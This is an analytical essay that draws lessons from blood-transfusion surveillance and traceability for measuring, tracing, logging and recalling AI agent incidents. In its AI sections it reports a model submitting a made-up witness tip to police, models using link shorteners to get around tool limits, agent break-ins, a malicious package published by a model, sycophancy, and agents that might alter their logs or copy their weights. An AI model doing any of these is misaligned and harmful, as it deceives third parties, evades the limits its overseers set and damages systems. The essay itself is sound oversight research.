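Consider an invented example. An old version of an agent completes 10,000 tasks and causes eight incidents. A new version completes the same number of tasks and causes 16. It works faster, takes more steps and handles more tasks in each conversation:

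| Unit | Old version | New version | Incidents per unit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100,000 | 400,000 | Halved | An agent that takes more steps looks safer |
| Conversations | 10,000 | 4,000 | Five times as high | A conversation may be one question or a week's work |
| Tasks | 10,000 | 10,000 | Doubled | Renaming a file counts the same as paying a supplier |
| Agent-hours | 2,000 | 1,000 | Four times as high | A faster agent looks more dangerous |
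| Consequential actions | 4,000 | 16,000 | Halved | Bad advice and failures to act do not count |

The developer could truthfully report that incidents per request had halved, even though a customer doing the same work as before would have twice as many incidents.

Incidents per consequential action is the best measure for studying an agent's controls, because a control might fail each time the agent takes such an action. A customer also needs to know the number of incidents per task. The new version in the example is safer each time it acts, but it takes four times as many risky actions to do the same work. A developer should therefore publish both rates and count the actions from an independent log.

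Other kinds of harm need other units of use. An agent may give dangerous medical advice without taking any consequential action, so the number of conversations about health would be a more useful denominator for such incidents.

### Why miles work for driverless cars

Among AI systems, driverless cars have the most developed denominator for incident rates, which is miles driven. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, analysed more than 270 million miles driven without a human driver up to June 2026. Its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026).

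Miles are a useful unit for comparing driverless cars with human drivers because both travel by the mile on the same roads. An odometer records the distance whether or not the journey went well, and a company can't shorten a mile to improve its rate. An injury crash is also fairly easy to recognise, and people outside the company, such as the police and the injured person, usually know about it. By contrast, an AI agent's tasks have no fixed size, there may be no figures for how often people make similar mistakes, and perhaps only the developer can see that something went wrong.

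Even so, a mile on a quiet suburban road carries less risk than one through a busy junction at night, so the human drivers in the comparison must have driven in similar places and conditions. Whether the human driving in Waymo's result is "comparable" depends on how well the analysis matched those places and conditions.

The comparison also assumes that the same share of crashes is reported on both sides, or that the analysts have corrected for any difference. People do not report every minor injury to the police, while a company with cameras on its cars should know about nearly every crash. Suppose Waymo recorded all its injury crashes and the figures for human drivers included only 70% of theirs. If the analysts had not corrected for this, the true reduction would be about 87% instead of 82%. If they had corrected for more missing human crashes than there were, the true reduction would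 be smaller than 82%.

A crash rate leaves out failures that don't end in a crash. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries, so an injury-crash rate would not include these incidents, but the regulator still had good reason to treat them as a warning.

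### When nothing has gone wrong yet

A developer may run an agent on thousands of tasks without an incident. The observed incident rate is then zero, even though some risk remains. If each task has a probability p of causing an incident, the chance of no incidents in n independent tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean record is about 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

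After 10,000 tasks without an incident, for example, the 95% upper limit is about one incident in 3,300 tasks. If customers then ran the agent on a million tasks a day, there could be up to about 300 incidents a day at that limit. France reported no deaths from ABO-incompatible red cells in the ten-year study, which covered about 25 million units, so by the same rule the risk of a reported death was probably below 1 in 8 million units.

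Measuring the rate of a serious harm takes a very long record of use. If a fleet of driverless cars covered 270 million miles without a death, that would show only that its rate was below about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. This limit is close to the average for all driving in the United States, so the record would not show that the cars prevented deaths.

The rule also assumes that monitors would notice every incident. If they catch only half, the limit doubles to 6 ÷ n. The tasks must also be independent and typical of real use. Ten thousand attempts at the same easy job are weak evidence about a difficult one. Tests can also be too hard to represent ordinary use. OpenAI measured how often a model failed to confess on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour, so multiplying that rate by the number of customers would not give a reliable estimate of failures in ordinary use.

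SHOT can combine eleven years of data because a unit of red cells in 2025 is much like one in 2015. A new version of a model may behave differently from the last, so a clean record for the old version does not put a reliable limit on the new one's incident rate. A single update, for example, made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Waymo's 270 million miles also cover successive versions of its software, and their average incident rate could hide a recent version that is better or worse than the rest.

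Whether this restart matters depends on how much people use the system and how rare the harm is. Showing that incidents occur in fewer than one in a million tasks takes three million tasks without an incident. If a developer replaces its model every two months, the system must complete 50,000 tasks a day to reach that total before the next replacement. A popular agent could easily do that, whereas British hospitals take about two years to receive three million units of red cells. A specialised agent that only a few hospitals use might never complete enough tasks between replacements.

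A developer can learn more quickly by giving the old and new versions random halves of the same work. If the same monitors watch both and catch the same share of each version's incidents, that share cancels out when the developer divides one incident rate by the other, so the comparison is fair even if most incidents go unnoticed. The comparison would fail if the new version's incidents were harder to spot, like the unmentioned shortcuts in Google's training run.

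## Tracing a unit of blood and tracing a model's action

A hospital can work out which patient to call back about an infection only if somebody can follow each unit of blood from the donor to the recipient and back again. De Jonge and colleagues call this traceability. An incident rate, such as one infection per million transfusions, doesn't identify the patient. Someone investigating an AI agent's unwanted message similarly needs to know which model sent it, who was running the model, and who received it.

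### One number on every bag

Blood services in many countries label donations according to ISBT 128, an international standard maintained by the nonprofit ICCBBA. Each donation gets a 13-character number. In E0023 21 123456, an example from ICCBBA's *ISBT 128 and Traceability*, E0023 is the code of a blood bank in La Rioja, Spain, 21 is the year, and 123456 is the donation's number in that blood bank's sequence. Each number stays unique for 100 years, according to ICCBBA's *What is an ISBT 128 Donation Identification Number?*.

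JPAC's *Red Book Chapter 23* (2026) requires staff in the United Kingdom to apply the number at the time of donation to the main pack, the smaller packs connected to it, the samples and the documents. The blood and the test tubes soon go to different places, so if a laboratory numbered the tubes later, a mix-up could attach one donor's clean test result to another donor's infected blood.

The red cells and plasma from one donation share a donation number, so identifying a single bag also requires a product code. In the code E0401VA0, the first five characters describe a type of red cell component, V means that the donor was a volunteer, and A0 marks the first part of a divided unit. The second part would be E0401VB0. Hospitals need to distinguish these parts when several babies receive small doses from one bag.

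People sometimes have to type the donation number, so the label also has a check character to catch typing errors. The calculation starts at zero and takes the 13 characters in order, with A counting as 10, B as 11 and so on. For each character, it adds the value to the total, doubles the result and keeps the remainder after division by 37. It then subtracts the final remainder from 38, and subtracts 37 if the answer is 37 or more. For E0023 21 123456, the final remainder is 12, which gives 26, or Q. If somebody swaps the 4 and the 5, the answer becomes M and the computer can reject the entry. The check cannot detect a correctly typed number from the wrong bag.

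No single organisation holds the full record from donor to patient. ICCBBA keeps no records of donors or recipients. The blood service knows who gave the blood and which hospital received each component, and the hospital knows which patient each component was for.

The hospital's laboratory also has to confirm what happened to the unit after issuing it, because a ward may return it, discard it or give it to the wrong person. A 2005 EU directive requires a procedure to verify that each unit was given to the intended recipient or, if it was not, to find out what happened to it. Some hospitals scan the bag and the patient's wristband. In others, a nurse signs a tag from the bag and sends it back, and laboratory staff have to follow up on any missing tags.

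### Thirty years of records

The EU's blood directive, *Directive 2002/98/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2003), requires member states to ensure that blood can be traced from donor to recipient and back, and that the necessary data are kept for at least 30 years. *Commission Directive 2005/61/EC* (2005), which sets out the details, applies this to blood services, hospital blood banks and other facilities. It also requires the data to be kept on a "readable storage medium", so a tape that no working machine can play would not be enough. A summary by the European Parliament gives a minimum of 15 years for other records. The longer period makes sense for the link between donor and recipient because some infections take decades to cause symptoms.

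A 2024 EU regulation on substances of human origin will replace the blood directive from 7 August 2027. It keeps the 30-year minimum for storing tracing records. The main change is that one set of rules will apply directly in every member state and cover blood, tissues and cells, along with substances the old directives left out, such as donated breast milk. This could help with tracing when a donor has given more than one of these. Great Britain is outside the regulation, but its own rules also require records to be kept for 30 years.

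### Searching in both directions

Suppose a patient develops hepatitis after receiving six units of red cells. The hospital looks up the six donation numbers, and the blood service identifies the donors and checks or repeats their tests. If one donor is infected, the service does a look-back, in which it lists everything the donor gave while possibly infectious and asks hospitals which patients received it. A donor who gave blood three times a year for four years, with two components made from each donation, could have exposed 24 patients, including the first patient.

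A search can also lead to something other than a donor. De Jonge and colleagues describe a cluster of transfusion reactions in several American states in 2000. The patients had received red cells and mainly complained of back pain. Investigators found an association with one type of filter used to remove white cells, which a record of donors alone would not have revealed.

The most impressive British use of tracing concerned variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD), a fatal brain disease that people had caught by eating beef from infected cattle. Nobody knew whether blood could also spread it, and there was no test for screening donors. In 1997, the UK blood services and the national CJD surveillance unit in Edinburgh started the Transfusion Medicine Epidemiology Review, which worked as follows:

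1. The surveillance unit gave the blood services the names of vCJD patients who were old enough to have donated.
2. The services searched their records for these patients' donations and the components made from them.
3. Hospitals identified the recipients.
4. Researchers compared the recipients with the register of CJD cases and followed their death certificates.

The study also traced back from vCJD patients who had received transfusions to their donors. For comparison, it ran the same searches for sporadic CJD, a different form of the disease.

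Llewelyn, Hewitt and colleagues reported the first result in 2004, in *Possible transmission of variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease by blood transfusion*. They found 48 people who had received blood from 15 donors with vCJD. One recipient fell ill six and a half years after the transfusion, and the donor had felt well for three and a half years after donating. The recipient could have caught the disease from beef, but the researchers estimated that, without transmission by blood, the chance of seeing a case in the group was between 1 in 15,000 and 1 in 30,000.

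The study eventually traced 67 recipients of blood from 18 such donors. Three developed vCJD, and a fourth, who died of something else, had signs of the infection in the spleen. Two of the four had received blood from the same donor. The study found no similar cases among recipients of blood from donors with sporadic CJD. With four cases, coincidence was no longer a serious explanation.

Four out of 67 is about 6%, which probably underestimates the risk because many recipients died of their original illness before vCJD would have had time to develop. Ordinary reporting would probably have missed the connection, since a doctor who saw one of these patients years later had no reason to suspect a transfusion rather than beef.

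### Where the records ran out

Tracing missed many of the people who caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Britain began screening donations for the virus in September 1991 but did not announce a national look-back until January 1995. The search started from donors who tested positive when they came back to give blood. It missed the recipients of infected donors who had stopped giving before 1991, because nobody had tested those donors.

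Even when the donor was known, the search could fail at the hospital. The Infected Blood Inquiry heard from many people whose medical records were lost or destroyed, or did not mention the transfusion. Some struggled to prove that they qualified for financial support. The Inquiry recommended that doctors offer a hepatitis C test to anyone who had a transfusion before 1996, and ask new patients whether they had such a transfusion. This approach is far less precise than a look-back, but it can work when only the patient remembers the transfusion.

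Tracing donated blood can miss many recipients even when each set of records is mostly complete. If the records linking donor to component, component to hospital, and hospital to patient were each 90% complete, and their gaps were unrelated, a search would find only about 73% of recipients (0.9³).

### The same chain for an AI agent

An AI agent's action has no bag to put a label on, but most parts of the blood record have a rough counterpart:

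| Blood | AI agent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Donation number | Identifier of the conversation or run | Outsiders usually cannot see it |
| Donor | Exact model version | One product name may cover several versions |
| Processing | System instructions and supporting software | Companies can change them without changing the model |
| Type of component | Tools and permissions | The user may hold part of the record |
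| Hospital | Operator | May be unknown to those affected |
| Transfusion record | Log of actions | May be deleted within weeks |
| Recipient | People affected | May have no connection with the operator |

Ezell and colleagues recommend that incident reports name the exact version of the model and the system around it, so that investigators can recognise incidents with a common source. They also want developers to keep a change log for each new version. If ten customers report the same fault in one week, the log could show which update they have in common.

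Recording the model's version is not enough, because a company can also change a model's behaviour through its system instructions, the standing text sent with every request. In May 2025, somebody changed the instructions for Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, and it began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A record that gave only the model's name would have led investigators to the wrong part of the system, as a list of donors would have in the case of the American filter.

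The record of tools and permissions should include what the agent could reach, whose password or account it used, and the tool's state before and after use. Users have some of this information, such as their browser settings, and Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers ask them to volunteer it. The log also has to record where each request ended up. Anthropic found that its models sometimes used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. A log that listed only the short link might not show which site the model had reached.

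The operator is whoever sets the agent to work, such as a customer of the company that built it. Agents can also hand parts of a task to other agents. If each of those starts its own log with a new identifier, an investigator may be unable to find out who gave the original instruction. The ISBT system avoids this problem by keeping the original donation number on every part of a divided unit of blood, and agents could pass on the original task's identifier in the same way.

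Ezell and colleagues want the log to record all inputs and outputs of the model and each other component, with times, the version and anonymised identifiers for the user and session. A user who reports a problem to OpenAI can include a conversation ID, which the company can use to find the relevant log. The ID works much like a donation number, but only for someone who took part in the conversation.

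People outside the conversation are the hardest to trace. A hospital can trace the patients it transfuses through a wristband, an address and usually a doctor, but an agent can email a stranger or alter a file that thousands of people download. The EU AI Act addresses this for one sensitive use by requiring systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features to log the input that led to each match and who verified the result.

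### Finding out whose agent it was

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 shows the tracing problem from the victim's side. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the attack from start to finish. OpenAI revealed on 21 July that the attack came from agents built on two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). The public therefore knew about the attack for five days before learning whose models were responsible.

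A cryptographic signature on each request an agent sends could provide the more reliable attribution that GovAI recommends. The receiving website's operator could then check which company was responsible and quote an identifier when making a complaint. The operator wouldn't need to know the user's name, just as a nurse can report a donation number without knowing who the donor is.

An agent that has escaped its operator's control might not send the signature, and a criminal would leave it out on purpose. Adding the signature outside the model would be safer, at the monitored gateway through which NIST, NSA and CISA recommend routing an agent's network traffic. The gateway would sign a misbehaving agent's traffic unless the agent found a way around it. A website could treat unsigned traffic with more suspicion, but for years much of that traffic would come from harmless agents whose makers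 had not adopted the system.

Attribution also requires evidence that survives the incident. The federal agencies include collecting, keeping and analysing evidence among their ten practices, and Hoefer notes that they call for tamper-resistant logs and a reconstruction of what the agent did. Tamper resistance matters more here than in a hospital, because a capable agent with access to its own log could change it. The agencies also recommend single-use computing environments where possible. To keep the evidence, a developer that follows this advice has to copy the logs elsewhere before deleting the environment.

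Logs are useful only if someone reads them. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic about its models' break-ins, the Office of Rep. Casar asked whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them. The office complained that Anthropic's earlier response had not addressed the question.

Once investigators identify a source, they can check what else it affected. All four known break-ins by Anthropic's models happened in tests built by the same outside partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The partner's other tests are therefore an obvious place to look, much as a blood service checks an infected donor's other donations. For AI, the common source may be a test environment, a tool or an instruction rather than the model.

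### A false tip in a murder case

A false tip from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, reached the Philadelphia police through a website on unsolved murders at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026. The model wrote that it might have information and recalled seeing a person who matched the description near the street named on the page, but it had made up the sighting.

ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model sent the tip while Anthropic was having it invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October.

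A trace of the case, item by item, would look like this:

| Item | What is known |
|---|---|
| Model version | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| System instructions | Several actions forbidden, but not form submissions |
| Tools and permissions | Access to live websites |
| Operator | Anthropic |
| Log | Still available after 72 days |
| People affected | The police, and potentially the victim's family and any suspect |
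| What became of the action | Police systems marked the tip as spam, and it never reached detectives |

Anthropic could trace the tip from its own log to the police, but the police could not trace it back because its published wording does not identify a model or a company. If detectives had followed it up, they would have been looking for a witness who did not exist, perhaps delaying work on another lead.

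Only the police could supply the last row of the table. Anthropic might see from its log that the form had gone through, but not that a spam filter had then caught the tip. A blood laboratory likewise doesn't know what happened to a unit until the ward confirms it. The laboratory can insist on an answer because the hospital has a duty to account for the blood, whereas an AI developer can only ask an outside party. The police have not said which murder the tip concerned, so the public cannot tell whether anyone informed the family.

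Even if Anthropic had called on the day it discovered the tip, the police would have waited 72 days instead of 81. A routine search of the test logs for submitted forms would have helped much more than a shorter deadline.

### How long to keep an agent's logs

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. The provider and the organisation that uses the system must each keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless another law, such as one on data protection, provides otherwise. These duties take effect at the same time as the other high-risk rules, in December 2027 at the earliest. Providers must also keep technical documentation for 10 years, so an investigator may be able to study a system's design long after the logs of its actions have been deleted.

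AI companies often keep less. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a usage policy violation. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers "zero data retention", under which they normally stored nothing.

| Record | Retention period |
|---|---|
| EU traceability data for blood | At least 30 years |
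| Other EU blood records | At least 15 years |
| Technical documentation under the AI Act | 10 years |
| Information on serious incidents under the EU's Code of Practice | At least 5 years |
| Logs of high-risk systems under the AI Act | At least 6 months |
| Anthropic's default in 2025 | 30 days |

A log has to last until somebody discovers the incident. If Anthropic had applied its 30-day default to the Philadelphia test, the record would have been deleted six weeks before anyone looked. Keeping logs for six months would have preserved that record, but not the record of the break-in that one of Anthropic's models carried out in January 2026, which the company found only in August. The Code of Practice's five-year period and Anthropic's two-year period both apply only after someone has noticed a problem.

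Few AI incidents would justify keeping records for 30 years. A false tip does its damage within weeks, while hepatitis C can take decades to cause harm. But some agent actions could have delayed effects. GovAI mentions agents that attempted to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Such code might go unnoticed for years, and whoever found it would want to know what else the same agent had written. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for longer when an agent handles riskier work, such as financial decisions or purchases from a user's account, even if nobody has reported an incident.

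### The privacy objection

Keeping logs for a long time is dangerous because they contain what people tell an AI system. A conversation may cover an illness, a divorce or a company's plans, and the longer a developer keeps it, the more chances a thief has to steal it or a court has to demand it. In May 2025, a judge in the *New York Times* copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had chosen to delete. The order remained in force until September. EU data protection law also forbids keeping personal data for longer than necessary, and a developer could cite a possible future investigation to justify keeping almost anything.

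Blood services faced a similar objection, since donors disclose details of their health and sex lives. In its proposal for the blood directive, the European Commission (2000) described anonymity between donor and recipient as a founding principle of transfusion and said donors needed assurances that any future tracing would be confidential. Tracing can stay confidential because the records are divided. Someone who stole the hospital's list would learn which patients received which units, but not who donated them.

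An AI developer could similarly keep a short index for years and the full conversations for weeks. The index would record the run, the model version, the operator, the tools and the time of each outside action, but not the text of the conversations. In the Philadelphia case, an index entry for a form Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted to the police website at 11:27 p.m. would have been enough to find the tip, because the police had the wording. The entry would not have included the model's instructions, so the developer would need to store those separately.

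An index is still sensitive. A list of when someone used an agent for mental health support reveals something about them even without the conversations, and pseudonyms offer limited protection if the pattern of use is distinctive. An index would also help little with incidents where the harm is in the words themselves, such as dangerous medical advice, though customers with zero retention may accept that limitation. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that a full investigation may be impossible in such cases and suggest that strict eligibility rules could at least reduce misuse.

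The privacy objection to keeping logs is much weaker for a developer's own tests. The Philadelphia tip, the visa applications and the break-ins by Anthropic's models all came from tests in which no customer was confiding in the model. Developers could keep logs of such tests for several years with little harm to anyone's privacy. They should do so because their tests have produced many of the incidents that went undetected for longest.

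### Calling back blood and calling back models

When a blood service learns that a donation may be infected, it tells hospitals to set aside any remaining components from that donor. The EU's blood directive requires a procedure to withdraw them "accurately, efficiently and verifiably", and since 2014 national authorities have had a rapid alert system for urgent warnings across borders. Speed matters because British hospitals can store red cells for only 35 days, so if a warning comes months later, a patient has usually received them already. Frozen plasma keeps for years and may still be unused. Doctors can't take back blood after a transfusion, but they can offer the patient tests and treatment.

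A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it from every customer at once. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, rolling it back within days of its release. A developer can also isolate a model before release. According to Casar's office, OpenAI quarantined the internal research model at the centre of the Hugging Face break-in and delayed its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards.

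Withdrawal is sometimes the wrong remedy. Claude Haiku 4.5 had been available since October 2025 (Anthropic, *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*, 2025). Removing it after the Philadelphia tip would have disrupted customers whose systems relied on it and left the gap in the test instructions in place for the next model. Anthropic instead cut off live web access in its internal evaluations, as Southern reported.

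Switching off a model also doesn't undo what it has already done. One of Anthropic's models published a malicious software package that 15 systems downloaded. Deleting the model that day would not have removed the package from those systems. The developer would need to know which systems they were, which again depends on traceability. A recall has to cover the agent's messages, files and code as well as the model.

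A developer cannot withdraw a model's weights after publishing them. It can post a warning and a corrected version, and a site such as Hugging Face can remove the download page, but the copies on other people's computers will still work. Some users will have modified the model and passed it on under another name, so even a complete list of the original downloads would not show who has those copies or how they are using them. A blood service would have the same problem if hospitals could duplicate its units, relabel them and give them away.

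Open weights do help investigators in one way, because anyone who kept a copy can run that exact version years later. Outsiders can re-examine a retired hosted model only if the developer has kept it and gives them access.

A hosted model could also become impossible to recall if someone stole its weights or an agent copied them to another computer, because stopping the original would not stop the copy. NIST, NSA and CISA therefore tell developers to pay particular attention to channels through which the weights could be copied, and to build ways to stop an agent quickly.

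## Which transfusion harms fell, and why

Withdrawing a contaminated unit protects patients who have not yet received it. Protecting later patients requires changing how blood services prepare blood or how hospitals use it. Surveillance can help by revealing a danger nobody had understood or by measuring whether a remedy worked, but only the first can reduce harm. Narayan, in *Key Messages and Progress Update*, credits the near-disappearance of several transfusion harms to the staff who reported incidents and acted on the lessons. The records support this claim much better for some harms than for others.

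### Lung injury and male plasma

In transfusion-related acute lung injury, fluid leaks into the patient's lungs. The usual cause is antibodies in the donor's plasma that react with the patient's white cells. Donors who have been pregnant are more likely to carry these antibodies, as *Beyond histocompatibility* explains.

Surveillance of transfusion-related acute lung injury came before the remedy. *Serious Hazards of Transfusion (SHOT) haemovigilance and progress is improving transfusion safety*, a 2013 review by Bolton-Maggs and Cohen, reports that SHOT's case reviews found that platelets and plasma carried seven to eight times the risk of red cells, and that the cases involved female donors. SHOT's 2000–01 report recommended that the blood services consider no longer suspending pooled platelets in women's plasma. In 2003 the services began to prefer male donors for fresh frozen plasma,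 and they made a similar change for pooled platelets. Suspected cases fell from 36 in 2003, with seven deaths, to 11 in 2012, with none.

No single hospital could have found this pattern, because the cases were too rare. Even in the peak year, there were 36 cases among roughly 400 hospitals, a rate of about one case per hospital every 11 years.

The comparison slightly overstates the policy's effect because 2003 was the worst year. SHOT also began to count unexplained breathlessness separately in 2008, which may have moved some cases out of the lung injury category. But the fall was already clear by then. *All-male plasma makes UK TRALI tumble* (Paxton, 2007) quotes an American specialist who put the fall at more than 75%, and at more than 90% for fatal cases.

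*Ten years of hemovigilance reports of transfusion-related acute lung injury* (Chapman, Stainsby and colleagues, 2009) assessed the policy using 195 reports from 1996 to 2006. From 1999, SHOT graded these reports partly by testing whether the donor's antibodies matched the patient's white cells. This is a weakness, because a policy that removes the antibodies will also lower the grade of any remaining cases. The falls in deaths and in suspected cases of all grades do not have this problem.

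Another study, cited in *Beyond histocompatibility*, actively looked for cases instead of waiting for reports, and found that the rate fell from 2.57 to 0.81 per 10,000 units after blood services began using less plasma from women. Nobody ran a randomised trial, but the timing, the mechanism and the agreement between two kinds of surveillance are strong evidence that the change lowered the rate. UK hospitals reported five cases in 2025, and SHOT's *Pulmonary Complications* (2026) found no donor antibodies behind any of them.

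### Graft-versus-host disease and filtered blood

Surveillance did not contribute to the decision that nearly eliminated transfusion-associated graft-versus-host disease. In this usually fatal condition, the donor's white cells survive in the patient and attack the patient's tissues. Hospitals try to prevent it by ordering irradiated blood for patients at risk, because irradiated white cells cannot multiply.

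In October 1997 the government's advisory committee on vCJD recommended removing white cells from as much of the blood supply as practicable, to guard against vCJD. *Insights into the Management of Emerging Infections* traces the advice to a then-unpublished mouse experiment in Zurich that tested which immune cells the disease needs to spread. The blood services began filtering out white cells in 1999, and SHOT received its last report of graft-versus-host disease from filtered blood in 2000–01. Cases of post-transfusion purpura, a sudden loss of platelets, also fell, from 9–11 a year to 1–3. Hospitals reported no cases of either condition in 2025.

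SHOT's contribution was to document this unplanned benefit. Over 11 years it received 877 reports of at-risk patients who had not been given irradiated blood, about 80 a year. None of them is known to have developed the disease from filtered blood. By the rule of three, this suggests the risk per mistake was below about 1 in 290. That would be weak evidence on its own, but national cases also fell. Staff kept forgetting to order irradiated blood, but the filter had made the mistake much less dangerous.

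### Bacteria in platelets

Blood services store platelets at room temperature, where bacteria from a donor's skin can multiply. By 2002 SHOT had received about two dozen reports of bacterial infection, six of them fatal. Most of the infections came from platelets and involved skin bacteria. Bolton-Maggs and Cohen suggest that doctors may have blamed such infections on patients' intravenous lines. SHOT recommended prevention because of the reports it received, although France and other countries had also noticed the same pattern.

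The blood services responded in two stages. In 2002 they began to divert the first 20 ml of each donation, which carries most of the skin bacteria, and improved how staff cleaned donors' arms. By 2011 all four services were also testing platelets for bacteria. Yawitch, Davison and Brailsford (2026), in *Transfusion-Transmitted Infections (TTI)*, list the confirmed incidents by year, which gives these rates:

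| Period | Precautions | Confirmed incidents | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1996–2001 | Neither | 22 | 4.2 |
| 2002–2010 | Diversion and better cleaning | 14 | 1.6 |
| 2011–2025 | Platelet testing as well | 1 | 0.07 |

There were no incidents in 2010, the year before testing was in place everywhere, but at a rate of 1.6 a year, a single year without incidents could be chance. At that rate, there would have been about 23 incidents over the next 15 years, instead of one. Testing therefore seems to explain most of the second fall, though the first stage prevented more infections per year. Canada also introduced diversion and testing, and its rate of bacterial contamination fell from 1 in 51,000 components in 2003 to 1 in 360,000 by the end of 2005.

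Tests on donated platelets can miss slow-growing bacteria. Laboratory staff take a sample at least 36 hours after the donation, release the platelets if nothing has grown after six or 12 hours, and keep monitoring the sample until day seven. In all three near misses of 2025, the first test was negative, but somebody noticed clumps or a white deposit before the transfusion.

### Deaths from mismatched blood

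The Royal College of Pathologists reports 15 deaths from ABO-incompatible red cells in 1996–2005 and seven in 2006–2022, a fall from about 1.5 a year to 0.4. If the risk had stayed the same, a split this uneven would happen by chance only about once in 300 times. Few hospitals took part in SHOT at first, so the early count is probably too low and the true fall larger.

The College attributes the fall to the Blood Safety and Quality Regulations 2005 and to new training and competency assessments. The regulations can explain only part of it, because they mostly govern blood services and laboratories, while most mix-ups happen at collection or the bedside. Training is a more plausible cause, but hospitals were also changing in other ways. After SHOT called for research in 2002, the health service set up national audits. These found that the share of patients wearing a wristband during transfusion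 rose from 86% in 2003 to 99.5% in 2011. Better intensive care may also have saved some patients who received the wrong blood.

The mix-ups themselves became rarer. The College counts 71 over the 13 years to 2022. According to SHOT's yearly figures, 31 of these happened in 2015 or later, so the rate fell from about eight a year in 2010–2014 to about four a year in 2015–2022. Hospitals have also used less blood, but their use fell by less than half, so it can't explain the whole decline.

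The annual figures for these transfusions show no clear decline since 2015, although Narayan writes that the transfusions "continue to decline". In 2017 the Department of Health issued an alert encouraging hospitals to use a bedside checklist, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *2024 bedside transfusion key points*. Hospitals reported 11 cases in the three years to 2017 and 33 in the next eight years, or about four a year in both periods.

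### The harms that grew

Errors made up 83.0% of the reports SHOT analysed for 2025. This is a poor measure of progress, because the share rises when other harms disappear, even if staff make no more mistakes. The counts are more informative:

| Measure | Earlier year | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of wrong blood in tube | 899 (2024) | 992 |
| Cases of circulatory overload | 86 (2016) | 214 |
| Deaths from circulatory overload | 8 (2022) | 24 |
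| Delayed transfusions | 12 (2011) | 308 |
| Deaths involving delayed transfusions | 1 (2011) | 15 |
| All transfusion-related deaths | 12 (2010) | 54 |

SHOT's *Near Miss (NM) Reporting* (2026) records an increase in mislabelled samples. Laboratories also missed a national target to halve their errors by September 2012.

National alerts did not reverse these trends. The first alert about delayed transfusions, which the College dates to 2009, also required hospitals to report such delays to SHOT, so it probably raised the count. A second followed in 2022, but reports rose from 205 that year to 308 in 2025, and deaths from 13 to 15 (McCullagh, Bolton-Maggs and Rosa, 2026, *Delayed Transfusions*). In one case from 2025, a newborn baby waited about 25 minutes for blood. The laboratory had issued it within five minutes, but the person carrying it could not get into the operating theatres, and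 by then the baby had been moved to another unit. The baby died that evening, and SHOT judged that the delay had possibly contributed.

An alert in April 2024 told hospitals in England to take a package of measures against circulatory overload. Reported cases rose from 172 in 2023 to 188 in 2024 and 214 in 2025. SHOT sees no sign so far that the alert reduced lung complications, and it cannot tell whether hospitals failed to carry out the measures, the measures did not work, or staff got better at recognising cases. An audit due in 2027 could help to distinguish between these explanations.

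### Why reported deaths rose

Hospitals reported an average of nine transfusion-related deaths a year in 2010–2012 and 50 a year in 2023–2025, even though they used less blood in the later period. Wider categories explain little of this increase, because SHOT was already collecting reports of overload and delays by 2008. However, the definition of overload did broaden. In 2006 it required four signs within six hours of the transfusion. It now requires three within 12 hours, and SHOT accepts cases up to 24 hours.

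Better reporting probably explains more of the increase. Between 2010 and 2025, reports of all kinds roughly doubled per component issued, while reported deaths rose fivefold. Reporting alone could explain that rise only if hospitals once missed a much larger share of deaths than of other incidents. That is possible for deaths from overload, which doctors can mistake for ordinary heart failure. Deaths that SHOT graded as only "possibly" related to transfusion rose from six to 38, while those graded certain or probable rose from six to 16, so some of the increase may reflect a greater willingness to report doubtful cases.

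The rise in delays is harder to dismiss as a change in reporting. Hospitals reported 211 delays with 15 deaths in 2011–2015, and 1,216 delays with 64 deaths in 2021–2025. If the only change had been that staff started reporting minor delays, the number of deaths would have changed little.

Deaths jumped from 17 in 2019 to 39 in 2020, the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, and have stayed at 35 or more. The jump fits better with overstretched hospitals and very ill patients than with a gradual improvement in reporting, which would not produce such a sudden rise. Deaths jumped again, from 38 to 59, in 2024, the year of the overload alert. A warning can make staff look for the harm it describes, so the count may rise even if patients are no worse off.

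According to Narayan and colleagues, patients are sicker than they used to be, and more of them have several illnesses. Even so, Grey and Firth (2026), in *Transfusion-Associated Circulatory Overload (TACO)*, judged 16 of the 24 overload deaths in 2025 potentially avoidable because the transfusion was unnecessary or too large. The overall rise most likely reflects both better recognition and a real increase in harm, but the figures do not show how much each contributed.

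### Changing the product or changing the staff

The clearest successes came from changes that four blood services made to the blood itself. Once a service filtered its blood, every hospital it supplied received filtered blood, and nurses had no extra step to remember. Preventing circulatory overload or a mix-up, however, requires thousands of doctors, nurses and porters to change what they do at every transfusion, often during an emergency.

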